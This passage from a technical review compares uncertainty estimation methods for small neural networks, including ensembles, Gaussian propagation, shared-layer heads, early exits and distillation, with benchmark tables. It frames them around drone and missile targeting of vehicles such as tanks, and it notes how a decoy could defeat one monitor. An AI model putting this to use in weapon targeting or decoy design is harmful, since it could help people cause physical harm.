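| One hidden layer of 100 units | 0.094 ms | 0.152 ms | 598 ms | 2.8 ms |
| LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 0.242 ms | 1.38 ms | 744 ms | 7.3 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 35 ms | 763 ms | 29 s | 1.05 s |

They report speed-ups of 38 to 3,936 times over sampling for these networks. But the sampling ran in Pyro, a general software package, while they had tuned the other two methods for the chip. An untuned ordinary pass through ResNet-18 took 0.98 seconds, and 30 of those come to 29.4 seconds, almost exactly the measured figure for sampling. With tuned passes, sampling would take little more than a second, so the real advantage for ResNet-18 is probably closer to 1.4 times. (Drawing the random weights would add something to the sampling time.)

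For ResNet-18, the single probabilistic pass takes as long as 22 ordinary passes, or 12 on the faster Cortex-A76. On the slower core, a deep ensemble of five would need about 175 ms, and ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout about 350 ms. The probabilistic pass does avoid sampling noise, which is considerable with five or ten samples.

The method looks much better for tiny networks. With one hidden layer, it takes 1.6 times as long as an ordinary pass, so it could suit a microcontroller with enough memory to store two numbers per weight.

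Gaussian propagation also needs special software. Standard neural network libraries have no operations that work on means and variances, so Klein and colleagues wrote their own and added them to TVM, a compiler that translates networks into code for particular chips. They measured the method on ordinary processor cores, and its speed on a Jetson's graphics processor could be quite different.

### Where the Gaussian pass breaks down

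A ResNet-18 trained directly with the probabilistic pass reached only 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Klein and colleagues therefore trained a variational network first, copied its means and variances across, multiplied all the variances by one factor and trained briefly with the new method. They chose the factor by checking how well the network detected unfamiliar images, which may inflate its detection scores.

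They also tried a version with uncertain weights only in the last layer. It took 36 ms, about as long as an ordinary pass, while the full version took 1,025 ms in the same comparison. The next table shows the results after the final training step, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but its images are harder to classify.

| Training images | Uncertain layers | Sampling: accuracy | Sampling: AUROC | Single pass: accuracy | Single pass: AUROC |
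|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 91.5% | 0.892 | 91.2% | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last only | 92.5% | 0.890 | 92.0% | 0.956 |
| CINIC-10 | All | 81.5% | 0.862 | 63.9% | 0.783 |
| CINIC-10 | Last only | 82.4% | 0.810 | 37.7% | 0.602 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version adds almost no time, causes no significant loss of accuracy and detects unfamiliar images better than sampling does. But on CINIC-10, it mislabels most familiar images and detects unfamiliar ones only a little better than guessing. A supplier who quoted only the CIFAR-10 figures would be very misleading.

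Klein and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption and the small number of uncertain weights become more limiting on harder tasks. That is plausible for the full network, but it doesn't seem to explain the last-layer result. When the features are fixed and the weights are independent Gaussians, each class score is exactly Gaussian, so the assumption introduces no error. Sampling from a network with equally few uncertain weights also reached 82.4%. The problem may instead lie in the conversion or in the final training step, which lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 37.7% while raising the AUROC from 0.503 to 0.602. If so, it may be fixable. In Klein's wider comparison, ensembles of last layers ran fastest.

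A different treatment of ReLU may also help. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) replaces each activation function with its tangent at the mean input. A ReLU unit with a positive mean input then passes the variance on unchanged, and one with a negative mean input outputs zero with no variance. This is cruder than moment matching when the mean input is near zero, but the arithmetic is simpler, and it works with either a Laplace approximation or a variational network.

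Li and colleagues' single-pass method did better than moment matching on four sets of small images, by every measure except calibration on one set. On pictures of clothing, for example, the expected calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.011. They also tested the method on overhead scenes, using a vision transformer with uncertain weights only in its last two blocks. Sampling from a Laplace approximation gave a calibration error of 0.113, and the single pass gave 0.013. Both were 90.6% accurate. Part of the gain in calibration may come from an extra scaling factor, which Li and colleagues fitted to held-back images for their own method.

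The straight-line method also assumes independence where it doesn't hold. Li and colleagues single out residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as somewhere this could do harm. ResNet-18 and most modern detectors have many of them. When a model had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the single pass was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for sampling from the same Gaussian.

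## Can one network imitate an ensemble in a single pass?

Gaussian propagation replaces an ensemble's members with a formula. Other methods keep separate members but have them share most of one network, which reduces storage and sometimes computation. Papers on these methods often describe getting uncertainty estimates in "a single forward pass", but the amount of computation in that pass varies widely.

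### One pass and one pass's arithmetic

Software can copy an image five times and send the copies through a network as one batch, as some versions of Monte Carlo dropout do. This counts as one forward pass but takes as much arithmetic as five. A chip with idle capacity still saves some time. A microcontroller processes the copies one after another, so it takes five times as long as it would for one copy.

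Other designs do reduce the arithmetic, either by computing a shared part once or by making the members smaller.

| Design | What the members share | What each member has to itself | Arithmetic for $M$ members, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | The main weights of every layer | Two short lists of multipliers per layer | About $M$ times |
| Tiny Deep Ensemble | Everything except the normalisation layers | Its own normalisation settings | About $M$ times |
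| Masksembles | Weights that several masks leave switched on | A fixed mask | Up to $M$ times |
| Multi-input multi-output (MIMO) | All the middle layers | An input slot and an output head | Slightly more than one |
| Packed-Ensembles | No weights | A group of channels in every layer | The designer's choice, often about one |
| Sub-ensembles and last-layer ensembles | The early layers | The last layer or layers | One, plus the extra heads |
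| Early exits | The layers before each exit | An output head partway through | One, plus the extra heads |

### Small changes to shared weights

*BatchEnsemble* (2020) gives every member the same large weight matrix $W$ and a small correction to it. The weights of member $i$ in a layer are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, $r_i$ has one number for each input of the layer and $s_i$ has one for each output. The software never has to build $W_i$. As *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022) sets out, it can multiply the inputs by $r_i$, apply the shared matrix and multiply the outputs by $s_i$, because

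$$\sum_k x_k W_{kj}\, r_{ik} s_{ij} = s_{ij} \sum_k (x_k r_{ik})\, W_{kj}.$$

Copies of an image with different multipliers can therefore go through $W$ together.

Each BatchEnsemble member adds only 1,024 numbers to a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, or 0.4% of the layer's 262,144 weights. Like Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble therefore helps when memory is scarce, but much less when time is the limit.

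In *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) describe the multipliers as the only computation that BatchEnsemble adds to a single network. But they also explain that the software repeats the batch once per member, which repeats the rest of the arithmetic for each member.

In *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (2024), Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori give each member even less of its own. Most image networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the signals between layers to a standard mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

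$$\bar y = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

($\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.) These settings make up only about 1% of a typical network's parameters, so storing a separate set for each member takes little extra memory. An engineer can also start from a trained network, freeze its weights and retrain only the normalisation layers, once per member.

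Ahmed and colleagues report that their ensemble has the same latency as a single network. That can't hold in general, because their single-pass mode runs every member's copy of the image through every convolution. It may be roughly true on a chip with a lot of idle capacity, but they give only relative latencies and don't name the device.

Their results also suggest that the members make mostly the same mistakes. An ordinary ensemble is usually more accurate at recognising images than one of its members, but Tiny Deep Ensemble with five members was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a single network for all five network designs they tried. For MobileNet-V2, which is meant for small devices, accuracy fell from 94.05% to 93.67%. On ten sets of numerical data, its predicted probabilities scored worse than a deep ensemble's every time, which they attribute to having optimised for the smallest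 prediction error rather than for this score.

They report that entropy rose by a larger proportion from familiar to unfamiliar images with their method than with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or BatchEnsemble. But an ensemble that is overconfident on familiar images has low entropy there, which by itself makes the proportional rise larger. An AUROC would show whether the ranking improved, but they don't give one.

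### Several small networks inside one

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network really does need only about one pass's arithmetic. Thuy and Benoit describe the procedure:

1. Widen the first layer so that it takes three images at once, and give the network three output heads.
2. In training, feed it three unrelated images, such as a tank, a bus and a truck, and train each head to label its own image.
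3. In use, feed it three copies of the same image and average the heads' answers.

To label three unrelated images, the network has to keep their signals apart, so training tends to divide it into three subnetworks. The network usually has room for them, because engineers can often remove 70–80% of a network's connections without losing accuracy. Three or four subnetworks usually work best, since with more, each has too little capacity. Embedded networks are already small, so they may not have room for even three. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) regard such designs as impractical on microcontrollers.

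Masksembles, which Durasov and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides the network with masks. It resembles Monte Carlo dropout, but the engineer draws a small set of masks before training and never changes them. Each mask switches off certain channels, the feature maps a layer produces. During training, each image passes through the network with one mask applied, and in use it passes through once per mask. Because the masks are fixed, the chip doesn't need random numbers. The engineer also chooses how much the masks overlap, from identical masks, which give a single network, to masks with no overlap, which give several separate small ones.

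Packed-Ensembles (Laurent et al., 2022) arranges the version without overlap so that a graphics processor can run all the members together. It splits each layer's channels into groups and connects each group only to the same group in the next layer. For a layer with 512 channels in and out, four groups of 128 channels need 4 × 128² = 65,536 weights, a quarter of the original number. The designer can then widen the members to 256 channels each, which brings the total to 4 × 256² = 262,144 weights, the same as the original layer.

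The members of a packed ensemble share no weights, so they are as independent as those of a deep ensemble, but each is much smaller than the single network the ensemble replaces. Using Packed-Ensembles therefore means choosing several small networks over one large one. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments with small language models, the single large network usually performed better.

### Shared early layers with several heads

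A sub-ensemble keeps one copy of the early layers and trains several copies of the later ones. The software computes the early layers once, which saves time just as caching does for Monte Carlo dropout. If the early layers take 90% of the time for a pass, five members take 1.4 times as long as one network, or about 17 ms for the 12 ms detector.

Copying only the later layers can still take a lot of memory, because they often hold most of the weights. In ResNet-32, a common image classifier, Ahmed and colleagues found about 75% of the parameters in the last two convolutional layers and the classifier. Five copies of those layers and one copy of the rest would take four times as much memory as a single network.

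Copying only the very last layer avoids this, but then the heads hardly differ. With fixed features and ordinary weight decay, the training loss of a last layer has a single lowest point, so heads with different random starting weights all end up with nearly the same weights. Repulsive last-layer ensembles, which Klein helped to develop, add a term to training that pushes the heads' predictions apart. It uses a measure of similarity between heads $i$ and $j$,

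$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_i - f_j \rVert}{\nu}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the list of head $i$'s predictions on a set of images and $\nu$ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 when two heads predict the same and approaches 0 as their predictions diverge. Training lowers the similarity while keeping the labels of the training images right.

The engineer has to choose which images to train the heads to disagree on. Using the training images makes the heads disagree where they should be confident. Klein recommends unlabelled images from elsewhere, or training images cut up so much that no label fits them.

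His thesis includes a test on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling unfamiliar pictures from clear digits and from ambiguous ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Unfamiliar or clear digit | Unfamiliar or ambiguous digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.0% | 0.028 | 0.977 | 0.761 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 83.3% | 0.050 | 0.990 | 0.939 |
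| Heads pushed apart on the training images | 83.2% | 0.012 | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| Heads pushed apart on cut-up images | 83.5% | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Heads pushed apart on letters | 83.5% | 0.012 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

The heads did better than a full ensemble on every measure except one accuracy figure, where the difference is negligible. The choice of extra images mattered most for ambiguous digits, where letters raised the AUROC from 0.954 to 0.995. A deep ensemble receives no such extra information, so the comparison partly measures the value of the extra images. Someone training a vehicle classifier would have to guess which unfamiliar objects it will meet. (A score based on how densely the training images fill the space around an image's features did better still, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000, but that is a different approach from an ensemble.)

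Klein also compiled the networks with TVM and timed them on two ARM processor cores. The figures are for LeNet-5, the same small digit classifier, with batches of 128 images.

| Processor core | One network | Ten heads on shared layers | Deep ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A72 | 8.2 ms | 7.9 ms | 81.7 ms |
| Cortex-A76 | 2.6 ms | 3.0 ms | 25.5 ms |

The ten heads added 2.7% to the arithmetic and almost nothing to the running time, so the network with ten heads ran 8.6 to 10 times as fast as the ensemble. In a still smaller network with two 50-unit layers, the heads made up most of the arithmetic, and the network ran only 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the ensemble.

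With a batch size of 1, as on a live video feed, the ten heads took 0.51 ms on the slower core, compared with 1.23 ms for the Probabilistic Forward Pass. In a separate experiment, Klein and colleagues measured 0.24 ms for an ordinary LeNet-5 pass on that core. The heads may therefore double the latency of such a small network when images arrive one at a time, though a comparison across experiments is loose.

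Klein compared Monte Carlo dropout with the other two methods on a simple task, fitting a noisy sine curve, but did not time it. Dropout did worst. Its uncertainty mostly did not rise where there were no training points, whatever activation function he used. Deep ensembles worked reliably with about ten members. The repulsive heads came close to them, but only with a suitable activation function and careful tuning of two settings, including the repulsion strength.

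### Early exits on microcontrollers

An early exit is an output head attached partway through a network. The image goes through the network once, each exit produces a prediction, and the software averages the predictions. Early exits behave somewhat like smaller networks, which can be less overconfident on degraded images. Ghanathe and Wilton trained networks of four sizes on CIFAR-10 and tested them on badly corrupted images. The largest had an expected calibration error of 0.43, while the other three had errors between 0.25 and 0.28.

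Early exits are also less accurate. In a three-stage network, an exit after the first stage was right 60% of the time and an exit after the second 71%, compared with 84% at the end. Early-exit ensembles make up for this with extra layers at each exit, which added 397,000 weights to that network.

Ghanathe and Wilton designed QUTE to avoid those layers. QUTE places several small heads at the end of the network and uses early exits only in training. Before each training batch, the software copies a small layer from each early exit into one of the final heads. That head then learns to work with what the early exit has learned. After training, the engineer deletes the early exits. The remaining heads add 8,200 weights.

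They tested it on two microcontroller boards, one with 2 MB of storage and one with 256 KB, using a small CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Method | Accuracy, larger board | Program size, larger board | Latency, larger board | Smaller board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83% | 344 KB | 58 ms | Fits; 291 ms |
| Deep ensemble of two | 88% | 423 KB | 116 ms | 1.9 KB too large |
| Early-exit ensemble | 85% | 736 KB | 65 ms | 270 KB too large |
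| QUTE | 85% | 355 KB | 60 ms | Fits; 298 ms |

The early-exit ensemble is far too big for the smaller board. The deep ensemble exceeded that board's storage by less than 1% and would have fit with slightly narrower members. On the larger board, the two-member ensemble was the most accurate of the four. Its main drawback is that it takes twice as long.

QUTE separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones about as well as the deep ensemble did. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.88 for the single network, 0.92 for the ensemble and 0.91 for QUTE. A tiny network trained on digits and tested on clothing had an AUROC of only 0.07, because it was nearly always more confident about the clothing than about the digits. The ensemble raised this to 0.78, QUTE to 0.84 and the early-exit ensemble to 0.85.

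*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses one network instead of an ensemble and measures how much that network's output changes from one input to the next. Its monitor stores the last 16 or 20 results and computes four quantities: how far the class probabilities have moved, how much the internal features have changed, how often the label has switched and how low the current confidence is. A formula fitted in advance combines them into one risk score, and the system withholds its answer when the score is high compared with recent ones.

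On the smaller board, neither a deep ensemble nor an early-exit ensemble for CIFAR-10 reportedly fitted in memory. The proposed monitor did, at 201 KB and 298 ms, compared with 188 KB and 291 ms for the plain network. It was also better at detecting accuracy drops caused by corrupted inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.66 on corrupted digits, compared with 0.55 for a deep ensemble and 0.54 for the plain network.

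These results need independent repetition. One table gives the plain CIFAR-10 network's latency on the larger board as 58.3 ms, and another gives 8.3 ms. In one comparison the monitor runs faster than the plain network, even though it does all the same work and more. The baseline methods' quality scores are identical to those in *QUTE*, so the memory failures may not be independent confirmation.

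The design also has two weaknesses for targeting. A decoy that looks like a tank in every frame gives perfectly steady output. The threshold also follows recent scores, and a controller limits how often the system may withhold an answer (15% of the time by default), so the system would accept most of its labels even if everything in view had become unfamiliar. The image tests used still pictures strung together, so they can't show how the design would perform on video.

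### Five sets of queries in one detector

Most of these designs have been tested on classifiers that label a whole image. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a detection transformer, an object detector whose encoder turns the image into features. Its decoder uses a few hundred learned vectors, called object queries, each of which searches the features for an object and returns a box, a label and a confidence. The queries also exchange information, which helps prevent two of them from reporting the same object.

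An existing training method speeds up learning by training five groups of queries side by side, then discards four of them. GroupEnsemble keeps all five:

1. The encoder processes the image once.
2. All five groups go through the decoder together. A mask stops the groups from exchanging information, so each returns its own complete list of detections.
3. The software puts boxes with the same label in one cluster if they overlap by at least 0.7.
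4. It averages the boxes in each cluster, giving confident ones more weight, and uses their spread as the uncertainty of the position.
5. It takes the highest confidence in the cluster and multiplies it by the share of groups that found the object. If two groups out of five find a truck and the higher confidence is 0.9, the system reports 0.36.

As in Akola and Franchi's tests, the ensemble was better or worse calibrated than a single detector depending on the merging rule. On street scenes in clear weather, the plain detector's calibration error was 11.8%. GroupEnsemble reduced it to 10.4%, but taking the highest confidence without the multiplication raised it to 13.4%, and averaging the confidences raised it to 14.1%.

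Yang and colleagues trained on clear street scenes, then tested on other clear scenes and on the same scenes with simulated fog that cut visibility to 150 metres. The next table scores detection quality from 0 to 100, with higher scores for correct labels and for boxes whose stated uncertainty matches their actual error.

| Method | Calibration error: clear | Calibration error: fog | Detection quality: clear | Detection quality: fog | Decoder latency |
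|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 11.8 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.7 ms |
| MC dropout, five samples | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 18.4 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.4 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 10.4 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 19.1 | 18.4 ms |

GroupEnsemble by itself was about as good as Monte Carlo dropout and took the same time. Combining the two gave the best detection quality in both conditions, and the ensemble gave the best calibration. The plain detector scored low on detection quality mostly because it doesn't estimate the uncertainty of its boxes. None of the methods improved accuracy much in fog. The plain detector's mean average precision fell from 37.8% to 26.1%, and the best of the others reached 26.6%.

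The latencies are a weaker guide to embedded hardware than they seem, because Yang and colleagues measured them on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card for desktop workstations, and timed only the decoder. They ran the ensemble's five decoders one after another to save memory, but ran the five dropout samples together, as they did the five query groups. All three methods put five sets of queries through a decoder, so the arithmetic is similar, and the difference between 18.4 and 53.4 ms comes largely from the card's idle capacity. A Jetson has less idle capacity, and even on the A6000 each group after the first added about 2 ms.

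The "ensemble" was also a weak version of a deep ensemble, because its five members had separate decoders but shared one frozen encoder. Sharing the encoder kept it to 89 million weights, whereas five complete detectors would need about 216 million. Five complete detectors might have been better calibrated in fog, but they would have been slower.

### What shared layers hide from every member

In every design except Packed-Ensembles, the more the members share, the less they can disagree about something the shared part missed. This is necessarily true of heads on shared layers, last-layer Laplace approximations and cached dropout. If an excavator produces the same features as a tank, every head treats the two alike, and adding heads or training them to differ can't change that.

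BatchEnsemble and Tiny Deep Ensemble are less limited, since their members differ from the early layers onwards. But a BatchEnsemble member can only scale a layer's inputs and outputs or flip their signs, with 1,024 numbers to adjust where an independent member would have 262,144. *BatchEnsemble* raises this limited flexibility as a concern when one network has to learn several very different tasks.

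The fog results are consistent with this weakness. GroupEnsemble's calibration error was higher than that of the ensemble, whose members shared less, by 0.6 points in clear weather and 2.3 points in fog. Sharing a decoder seems to have hurt calibration more when the images were unlike the training images, which is when the uncertainty estimate matters most. Experiments on full ensembles fit this pattern, since networks that shared part of their training disagreed less than fully independent ones.

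Other results suggest that sharing weights can sacrifice very little performance. Thuy and Benoit compared several efficient ensembles on computer-generated images of industrial parts, and BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble in both accuracy and uncertainty. MIMO did worse, as did snapshot ensembles, which save copies of one network at different points in its training. Klein's repulsive heads outperformed a deep ensemble on digits. On a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, Ghanathe and Wilton found that an early-exit ensemble gave better probabilities than a deep ensemble, even on corrupted images, although the deep ensemble did better on CIFAR-10.

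The favourable detection results mostly involve images that look nothing like the training images, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. Even a network with a narrow set of features will probably respond oddly to those. The logical argument applies to unfamiliar objects that closely resemble a known class, and the industrial parts may be the closest test of this here. A supplier who wants to show that a weight-sharing ensemble is good enough for targeting should compare it with an ensemble of fully separate networks on unfamiliar vehicles that look like the known ones.

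### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation does all the extra work on the ground. An engineer trains a deep ensemble, records its averaged probabilities for many images, and trains a single network, called the student, to reproduce them. The drone or missile carries only the student, which needs no more memory or computation than any other network of its size. Distillation takes more computation in training than the ensemble alone, because the student must be trained too.

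A student network trained on the ensemble's average prediction can learn how uncertain that average is, but not whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the members. If every member assigns equal probability to tank and truck, the average is the same as when half confidently predict tank and half confidently predict truck. The student gets the same target in both cases, so the ensemble's mutual information, which measures this disagreement, can't be recovered from the student's single output.

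One way to keep some of the disagreement between ensemble members is to have the student network output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set, as Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2019. With two classes, this takes two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The average probability of the first class is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger sum $a+b$ means the members agree more closely. For example, (50, 50) and (0.2, 0.2) both have an average of 0.5, but (50, 50) describes members that all answer close to 0.5, while (0.2, 0.2) describes members that mostly answer close to 0 or 1.

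Hydra, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives the student network several heads on shared layers and trains each to copy one ensemble member. Ghanathe and Wilton tested a version with very small heads. On digits and spoken commands, its probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's. On CIFAR-10 they were worse than a plain network's, and it scored 0.818 on a combined measure of correct labels, compared with 0.834 for the plain network and 0.877 for the ensemble. It was also slightly worse than the plain network at detecting drops in accuracy on corrupted digits and speech. Ghanathe and Wilton think its heads were too small to reproduce what the ensemble had learned, so larger heads might do better, though they would need more memory.

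The choice of images for distillation causes a further loss. Ensemble members agree on most of their training images because they have all learned the right labels. A student trained on those images has very little disagreement to copy, and its training doesn't determine how it should respond to an unfamiliar object. Unlabelled images of other vehicles and scenes would help, since the student can train on the ensemble's predictions for them. But how well the student imitates the ensemble then depends on which images were collected, whereas the ensemble's members can still disagree about an object missing from the collection.

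## Which method detects a shift best in side-by-side tests?

Full deep ensembles have the best overall record in side-by-side tests on shifted data, but that record comes mostly from image classifiers. In the test closest to a drone's workload, which used a small object detector in fog, rain and unfamiliar places, the detector's ordinary confidence score beat every added method. The results conflict partly because some studies measure whether confidence still matches accuracy on degraded images, while others measure whether uncertainty can be used to identify wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs.

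### Where the ensembles' reputation comes from

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then ran them on the test photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Every method used the same network design. An automatic search chose each method's settings, except on ImageNet.

The next table gives the expected calibration error across the distorted versions. The upper-quartile column shows how well calibrated a method remains under harder conditions, since a quarter of the versions had an error above that value.

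| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

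Dropout was about as well calibrated as the ensemble in typical CIFAR-10 conditions, but the ensemble was much better calibrated in the harder ones. The ensemble was also the most accurate method under shift. Temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation, cut the plain network's median calibration error on CIFAR-10 by more than half but helped much less when the distortion was strong.

There were two exceptions. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a variational network performed best under strong shifts, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits. In a test on predicting ad clicks, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input data. Dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once each entry had more than a 60% chance of being replaced. The ensemble's median calibration error in this test was 0.100, no better than the plain network's 0.097.

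Most of this evidence concerns known classes in degraded images. For unknown classes, Ovadia and colleagues compared the distributions of confidence and entropy values but didn't report an AUROC. In one such test, networks trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

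### Does the ranking survive in newer tests?

Deep ensembles do best on the original kind of test. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the 2019 protocol with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used the strongest distortions. A deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration, and it was also best at telling house numbers apart from images like those it was trained on. Dropout improved on the single network, and BatchEnsemble fell short of the deep ensemble. The order was different on shifted tabular data in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), where BatchEnsemble had the best uncertainty scores on census records and tied for first with the deep ensemble on speech sounds.

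Mucsányi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. It included a last-layer Laplace approximation and several single-pass methods. They searched for good settings for every method and repeated the final runs with five random seeds.

The shift-detection test mixed clean ImageNet photographs with mildly distorted ones. Among the methods that produce a range of predictions, the best was a "shallow ensemble", which has several heads on one shared network and beat the full deep ensemble. One possible reason is that every method started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so the deep ensemble's members were probably less independent than usual, as in de Jong and colleagues' fine-tuned ensemble.

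The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each known class, performed best overall. But Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on this exact strength of distortion, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. DDU, which scores how densely the training images fill the space around an image's features, came last with an AUROC of 0.675. A density score had come first in Klein's test on handwritten digits, where the unfamiliar inputs were different kinds of picture.

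On undistorted photographs, most methods, including the deep ensemble and dropout, came within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC for finding wrong answers. The Laplace approximation also did no better than the plain network on this task, although it was much better calibrated. Evidential networks, which are trained to output a measure of evidence for each class, found errors considerably better, but they classified less accurately. Their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy.

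The 2019 ranking therefore holds for accuracy and calibration on distorted photographs, but it is not a general rule for detecting shift. The Laplace approximation does not beat a full ensemble in any of the newer tests. Gillis and Trappenberg rate its last-layer version below independent ensembles, which agrees with Daxberger and colleagues' results on unfamiliar photographs.

### The formula can matter as much as the method

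A system must reduce an ensemble's outputs to a single number before comparing them with a threshold, and mutual information is only one way to do this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied six formulas to the same outputs. They used deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, Masksembles, Packed-Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks, and trained each ten times.

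The next table gives the AUROC for three of the formulas, averaged over the six kinds of model.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Distance measure | Hartley measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Ship photographs | Ships from other collections | 0.869 | 0.882 | 0.886 |
| Ship photographs | Distorted ship photographs | 0.825 | 0.851 | 0.856 |

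The distance measure adds up how far each member's probabilities lie from a central prediction. The Hartley measure takes the lowest and highest probability any member assigns to each class, and rises with the number of classes these ranges leave possible. On CIFAR-10, changing the formula raised the average AUROC by 0.064, more than three times the 0.018 gap between Laplace and an ensemble in Daxberger and colleagues' test.

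The distance measure and mutual information can rank images differently. Suppose two members give "tank" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for one image, and 0.9 and 1.0 for another. The distance measure is the same for both images because the gap is 0.1 each time. Mutual information is 0.007 bit for the first image and 0.052 bit for the second, because entropy changes faster near certainty. Mutual information can therefore rank a small disagreement about a familiar, easily recognised vehicle above a larger disagreement about an ambiguous one.

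The distance measure takes little computation, so it would suit a small computer. The Hartley measure has to consider every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and a detector with 80 classes has so many that the measure is impractical. The choice of formula mattered much less for finding errors. When Wang and colleagues withheld the most uncertain CIFAR-10 answers, the average scores of all six formulas were within 0.006 of one another. Those averages pool the six kinds of model, so they don't show which kind is best.

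### The small detector that did better without help

In *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection*, Hofstätter (2025) tested YOLO11n, the smallest version of a newer detector in the same family as the one on the Swedish drone. He trained it on street scenes from either Cityscapes or KITTI, both recorded mostly in clear weather. He then tested it on Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog or rain, and on two large collections with varied weather, places and cameras.

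There were four versions:

- The plain detector used one minus its highest class confidence as the uncertainty.
- The "ensemble" had three classification heads on one shared network. Its uncertainty was the entropy of their averaged probabilities.
- The Monte Carlo dropout version ran a single head 15 times, switched off random patches of its input each time, and also used entropy.
- The evidential version had one extra output, which estimated how much evidence supported the class scores.

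The next table averages the results over the four test sets. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty ranks wrong detections above correct ones. "Errors accepted" is the share of wrong detections that pass a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct ones, for the detectors trained on Cityscapes. The last column gives the speed on a 32-core server processor.

| Version | AUROC, trained on Cityscapes | AUROC, trained on KITTI | Errors accepted | Frames a second |
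|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 0.901 | 0.898 | 51% | 21.0 |
| Three heads | 0.827 | 0.794 | 74% | 16.2 |
| MC dropout | 0.824 | 0.800 | 72% | 6.8 |
| Evidential | 0.897 | 0.891 | 53% | 19.0 |

The plain detector scored best on all four uncertainty measures, for both training sets and every test set. The added methods didn't make up for this with better detection. With Cityscapes training, mean average precision was 27.8% for the plain and evidential versions, 27.3% for dropout and 26.4% for the three heads. With KITTI training, dropout was slightly ahead of the plain detector, at 25.7% to 25.2%. *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a summary published by the project's funder, netidee, recommends keeping the plain detector in this setting.

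The plain detector took 48 ms per frame, compared with 62 ms with three heads, 148 ms with dropout and 53 ms with the evidential output. These timings are useful mainly as ratios, because a Jetson would run the detector on its graphics processor. On a data-centre graphics processor, the dropout version was also about 70% slower than the plain one, even though it repeated only the head.

Lack of tuning doesn't seem to explain the result, because Hofstätter ran 100 trials to choose settings for each added method, while the plain detector had no uncertainty settings to tune. The test's design gives three other reasons for caution.

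Hofstätter froze the whole network except the classification part, so all three heads in the ensemble received the same features. This was therefore not a deep ensemble, and five separately trained detectors might have done better.

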